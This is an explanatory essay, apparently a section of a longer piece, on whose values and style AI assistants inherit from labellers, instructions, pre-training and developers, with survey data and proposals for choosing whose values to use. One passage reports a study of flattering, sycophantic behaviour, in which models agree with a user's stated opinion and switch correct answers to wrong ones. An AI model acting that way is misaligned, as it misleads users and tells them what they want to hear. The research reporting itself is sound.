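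Karpathy allowed two exceptions. Companies hire skilled labellers for some subjects, so asking a medical question is more like asking a doctor, although the model may lack the knowledge behind the doctor's answers. He said the comparison is also less accurate where reinforcement learning is involved, but thought this exception was small at the time. In an earlier post, also quoted by Willison, he called the reward model a "vibe check" that scores replies by what raters seem to like, and said nobody had convincingly shown true reinforcement learning at scale on open-ended tasks.

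The second exception has grown since then, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. But no program can check an answer about how to run a government, so Karpathy's comparison still matters most for questions of value and taste.

### Five possible sources

An assistant's values and style could come from the pre-training text, the labelling instructions, the labellers, a teacher model, or the developer's later choices, but Karpathy's slogan mentions only the labellers.

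Pre-training also influences reward models, the models that judge replies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, compares reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to a prompt, then compared the scores using lists of words that psychologists associate with particular values. The Llama-based models tended to favour words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about communion, such as love and belonging. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases with the same preference data. Even if a developer carefully chooses whose judgements to collect, the reward model's values may therefore also depend on its base model.

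Some of what users take for an assistant's opinions comes from labelling instructions. Karpathy says assistants call a subject "a debated question" because companies tell labellers to write that. Mary, his example of a labeller, is therefore partly giving the company's answer. InstructGPT's labelling form also directed labellers' attention to certain qualities, with boxes to mark replies that contained violent content, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. Ouyang and colleagues say that how different instructions affect the finished model needs more study.

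In many recent datasets, no labeller wrote the replies. WildChat's came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and Bhatia and colleagues suggest that this is why models trained on its replies gave more neutral political answers. A model trained on those replies copies labellers like Mary only indirectly, through text that OpenAI's training has also shaped.

Developers also choose the teacher model, filter its replies and set the rewards for later training. Google DeepMind found that the later stages matter little for most of Gemini's safety-related properties, but even then the developer chose the SFT data. Karpathy's comparison therefore fits the models of 2022 better than those of 2026, whose SFT examples come largely from other models.

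### The people behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than human values in general. They sent the labellers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 4, Bangladeshi 4, American 3; Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 1 each |
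| Age | 18–24: 5; 25–34: 9; 35–44: 2; 45–54: 2; 55–64: 1; 65 or over: 0 |
| Highest education | High school 2, undergraduate degree 10, master's degree 7 |
| Gender | Male 9, female 8, nonbinary or other 1 |
| Ethnicity (some gave more than one) | Southeast Asian 10, White 6, Latinx 3, Black 2, East Asian 1 |

Judging by the percentages, only 18 people answered the questions on nationality and gender, and only three of them were American. Most were young, and 17 of 19 had a degree. But half the team didn't reply, and the published results don't cover politics, religion or income, so the table can't show what the labellers believed.

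The labellers also disagreed with one another. An assistant trained on their replies learns a mixture of their habits that doesn't match any one labeller. Because of cost, most of the comparisons used in preference training were each judged by only one person, which hid many of the disagreements. Ouyang and colleagues add that averaging may be the wrong goal. For example, if a text could harm a minority group, the judgements of labellers from that group should perhaps count for more.

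Customers influenced the model too, because their prompts determined which tasks it practised. A customer might want a chatbot that keeps people on its website, even if those people don't want that. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so early users came disproportionately from the company's networks. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that labellers, researchers or customers are the right people to follow, and they say no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

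### Comparing models with the public

Since the labellers' own opinions are mostly unknown, researchers have compared models' answers with the public's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects such as guns, privacy and religion. They compared the probabilities each model gave the options with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

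Their measure takes the order of the options into account. If most people answer "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all". For a model's distribution $D_1$ and a group's distribution $D_2$ on a question with $N$ options, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_1, D_2)}{N-1}$$

where WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability by one option costs 1. The final score averages this over all the questions, and a score of 1 means a perfect match.

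Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of people choose the first of four options, 30% the second and 20% the third. If a model always chooses the first, matching people's answers would mean moving 30% of its probability by one step and 20% by two, a distance of 0.7. Its score is 1 − 0.7/3, or about 0.77, even though it picked the most popular answer. A model that always chooses the fourth option scores about 0.23.

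The table shows scores for davinci, an original GPT-3 base model, and the feedback-trained text-davinci-003.

| American group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Among these groups, the base model was closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while the later model was closest to liberals and people with high incomes. The later model was further from liberals than the base model was, though people often describe the change as a shift towards liberal views. It was closest to liberals because it had moved even further from everyone else. The companies disclosed little about how they made the two models, so the models may also differ in ways other than feedback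 training.

Part of the decline occurred because text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 0.99 on most questions, whereas people in any group disagree. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden over 99% of the time, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to a caricature of liberals. When they exaggerated each group's opinions so that the most common answer dominated, the model's answers matched those of liberals and moderates well. On some subjects, such as religion, its answers still aligned with those of conservatives.

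All nine models were less like the American public as a whole than any of the 60 groups was. Every model poorly represented people aged 65 or over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services, among other groups. Santurkar and colleagues note that no labellers in the InstructGPT survey were 65 or over. But they warn that their method can't recover the labellers' opinions, because OpenAI's production models used other data and other workers. The base models also represented older people poorly, so a lack of older labellers can't be the whole explanation.

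*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) extended the comparison beyond the United States by testing eight models on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. The models' answers were closer to opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt, and closer to present-day opinion than to that of earlier periods. Changing the prompt language brought a model's answers closer to those of people who speak that language in over 82% of 240 tests, covering ten countries. The labellers are the same whichever language a user writes in, so a model must also have learned associations between languages and opinions, probably much of them from pre-training.

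### What survey answers can show

A model's answer to a survey question can depend on what the user has already said. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how often models agree with a user's stated opinion, using questions from surveys of philosophers and language researchers and from a political quiz. A model that ignored the user's opinion would agree about 50% of the time. The base models of three open families, SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, agreed between 71.4% and 72.1% of the time on average. In one family, this rose to 96.1% after mid-training, before the main SFT stage.

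The same study measured how often a user's opinion made a model change a right answer to a wrong one. For SmolLM3, this rate was 65.9% in the base model, 24.5% after mid-training, 53.4% after SFT and 42.6% in the final version. SFT reversed much of the improvement from mid-training, and later training recovered some of it. If a user's opinion changes answers this easily, a survey that mentions the user's politics may measure the model's tendency to agree with the user more than any opinion of its own.

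The format of the questions also affects the answers. Developers had encouraged the models in Santurkar's study to avoid taking sides, but some of the models refused as few as 1–2% of the questions. When given a list of options, an assistant seems to give answers it might avoid in conversation. Röttger and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models answered a political test differently when they no longer had to choose from a list.

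Bhatia and colleagues' open questions avoid this problem. GPT-4o classified the answers, and two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92%. Open questions are closer to ordinary use, but they measure what an assistant says about immigration, not how it would help someone write an asylum application. People can also support free speech in a survey but delete critical comments from their own blogs. Survey answers are better evidence of a model's values when the model gives the same answers across question formats and acts on them in other tasks.

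Similar answers also don't show where a model's opinions came from. A model could agree with educated liberals because they labelled its data, because they wrote much of its pre-training text, or because its developer told labellers to be tolerant and cite scientific sources. Comparing a model before and after each training stage, as Bhatia and colleagues did, gives better evidence of the cause than comparing a finished model with the public.

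### Where "delve" came from

The best-known claim about labellers' influence is about style. By early 2024, readers had noticed that ChatGPT used "delve" unusually often, and the word was becoming much more common in scientific papers. In an April 2024 newsletter for *The Guardian*, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, Alex Hern suggested that workers in English-speaking African countries, whom AI companies pay to give feedback on models, might have taught ChatGPT their own formal style. "Delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

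This is plausible, but the link between the workers and "delve" is circumstantial. None of the InstructGPT labellers who gave a nationality in a survey was Nigerian or Kenyan, and only one, from Zimbabwe, was African. The survey covered half of an early team, and later models had other labellers. OpenAI used workers in Kenya, but *Time* reported in 2023 that they labelled violent and abusive text for a safety filter. That work would have given them little chance to teach a model to write "delve".

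In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that had become more common in scientific abstracts, probably because of language models. They found no evidence that models overuse these words because of the network's design, the training algorithm or the training data. Their tests of different models were consistent with a role for human feedback, but an online experiment gave a less clear result. Participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words, perhaps because it was already notorious.

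Their 2025 study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, provides stronger evidence. It used Meta's Llama to find words that feedback might have made more common, then asked people to choose between versions of a text with and without them. People tended to prefer the versions with these words. This suggests that labellers could have made the words more common by choosing replies that sounded polished, even if they never used the words themselves.

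The arithmetic also makes preference training a more likely route than copying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of labellers use "delve" ten times as often as the rest. A model that copies all the demonstrations perfectly would use it 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times as often as the other labellers do. Copying alone can't push a word's frequency above that of the people who use it most, but preference training can. If the reward model scores a reply half a point higher for containing "delve", and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.2, the best-fit model multiplies the odds of that reply by $e^{0.5/0.2}$, or about 12.

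The claim about African labellers has also affected African writers. In the essay *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me* (2025), Marcus Olang' says readers have mistaken his writing for a machine's. He attributes his style to Kenyan schools, which taught him a formal English inherited from British rule and rewarded balanced sentences and a wide vocabulary. He argues that ChatGPT sounds similar because it learned from large amounts of formal writing. If so, the resemblance comes from a shared standard of good English and could have arisen without Kenyan labellers.

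Juzek and Ward didn't find evidence that training data caused the overuse, which counts somewhat against a simple version of this explanation. But pre-training could have supplied the formal style, and human feedback could have made it more common. To settle this, a developer would have to compare how often the overused words appear in demonstrations and preferred replies from labellers in different countries, then retrain the model without the suspected group's work. No developer is known to have published such a test, so "delve" remains poor evidence about who trained a model and even worse evidence about who wrote a particular email.

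### Copying one labeller's habits

It is easier to show that a model can learn an individual's style. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used two datasets in which the same four people judged pairs of sentences and explained each decision. In the first dataset, they decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. In the second, they rated how closely one sentence paraphrased the other.

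The four writers had recognisable habits. One wrote the longest explanations, and another used the first person and words such as "might" most often. These habits were hard to see in a single explanation, because its content depended mainly on the sentences being judged. A classifier given one explanation from the first dataset identified its writer 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the researchers averaged groups of 50 explanations by the same person, accuracy rose to 96.4%.

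The researchers then tried to make small Qwen and Llama models imitate each person. One method put a description of the person's habits and 50 examples in the model's prompt. The other used SFT on the person's explanations, with a separate set of added parameters for each person. The table shows the average probability that a classifier assigned to the right person, given groups of the model's explanations.

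| Model and task | Description and 50 examples | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, does it follow? | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2, does it follow? | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3, paraphrase | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2, paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.96 |

SFT did much better than prompting on the first task, but on the second, prompting was nearly as good or slightly better. Prompting much larger models also narrowed the gap on several measures. In all four cases, further training to prefer the target person's explanation over another person's raised the score again. The other person's explanation was just as valid, so preference data can teach a personal style even when neither reply is better.

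Ordinary SFT data mix many labellers' replies without naming them, which makes individual habits harder to learn. When Chen and colleagues trained a single shared model and told it which person to imitate, the four styles became much less distinct. The study shows that SFT can copy one person's habits from a few hundred examples, but it covered only eight labelling histories, all in English, and short explanations instead of conversations. Whether a labeller's habits survive in a commercial assistant probably depends on how much of the data that labeller wrote and whether other labellers write similarly.

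### Choosing whose values to use

Tracing an assistant's values to their source doesn't settle whose values it should have. The simplest proposal is to recruit labellers who represent the people the assistant will affect. This would prevent a small group from deciding what counts as a good reply, and would give some influence to people missing from the usual labelling workforce, such as those over 65.

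Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, including samples designed to represent the populations of Britain and the United States. The participants rated replies from 21 models. Kirk and colleagues found that the choice of participants affects which models appear best.

Representative labellers don't guarantee a representative assistant. A program that always picks the most likely answer would still give every user the same view. Labellers also follow the company's instructions, so a varied team may write similar replies. Santurkar and colleagues point out that matching people's opinions exactly would also reproduce their prejudices.

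A second proposal is to let the public help write the instructions, which affect far more replies than any one labeller can write. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on principles for an assistant. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team turned the statements with the broadest support into a constitution, which had about a 50% overlap with Anthropic's own, and trained a model on it. This model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

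In this experiment, the company still chose the country, helped select the participants, removed some statements and rewrote the rest in a form suitable for training. Choosing statements with broad support also leaves out the questions on which people disagree most, which are the ones where it matters whose values the assistant has.

Publishing the rules requires less of the public. If people can read what a company's assistant is supposed to do, critics can object to particular lines, and customers who dislike the rules can go elsewhere. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge replies on contested subjects and compared their views with its published rules, the Model Spec. In *Collective alignment*, the company reports that people mostly agreed with the document and that it changed some passages where they didn't. But OpenAI decided which objections to accept,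 and publishing rules gives the public no power to change them.

The last proposal is to let users choose. Ouyang and colleagues suggest models that can represent the preferences of different groups, so that people who disagree don't have to share one assistant. This would preserve differences that the other three proposals tend to average away. In an early test, Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish Americans. Most models moved somewhat closer to each group's views, but the differences in how well they represented the groups usually stayed about the same. Users who choose a group may therefore get a poor imitation of its members.

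Better imitation would create other problems. An assistant that adopts its user's politics could reinforce them, especially if it already tends to agree with whatever the user says. Someone also has to decide which groups get a version and who speaks for each group. Ouyang and colleagues note that a model built for one group can affect people outside it. For example, a tenant might choose an assistant that writes insulting poems, and the landlord who receives one had no say in the choice.
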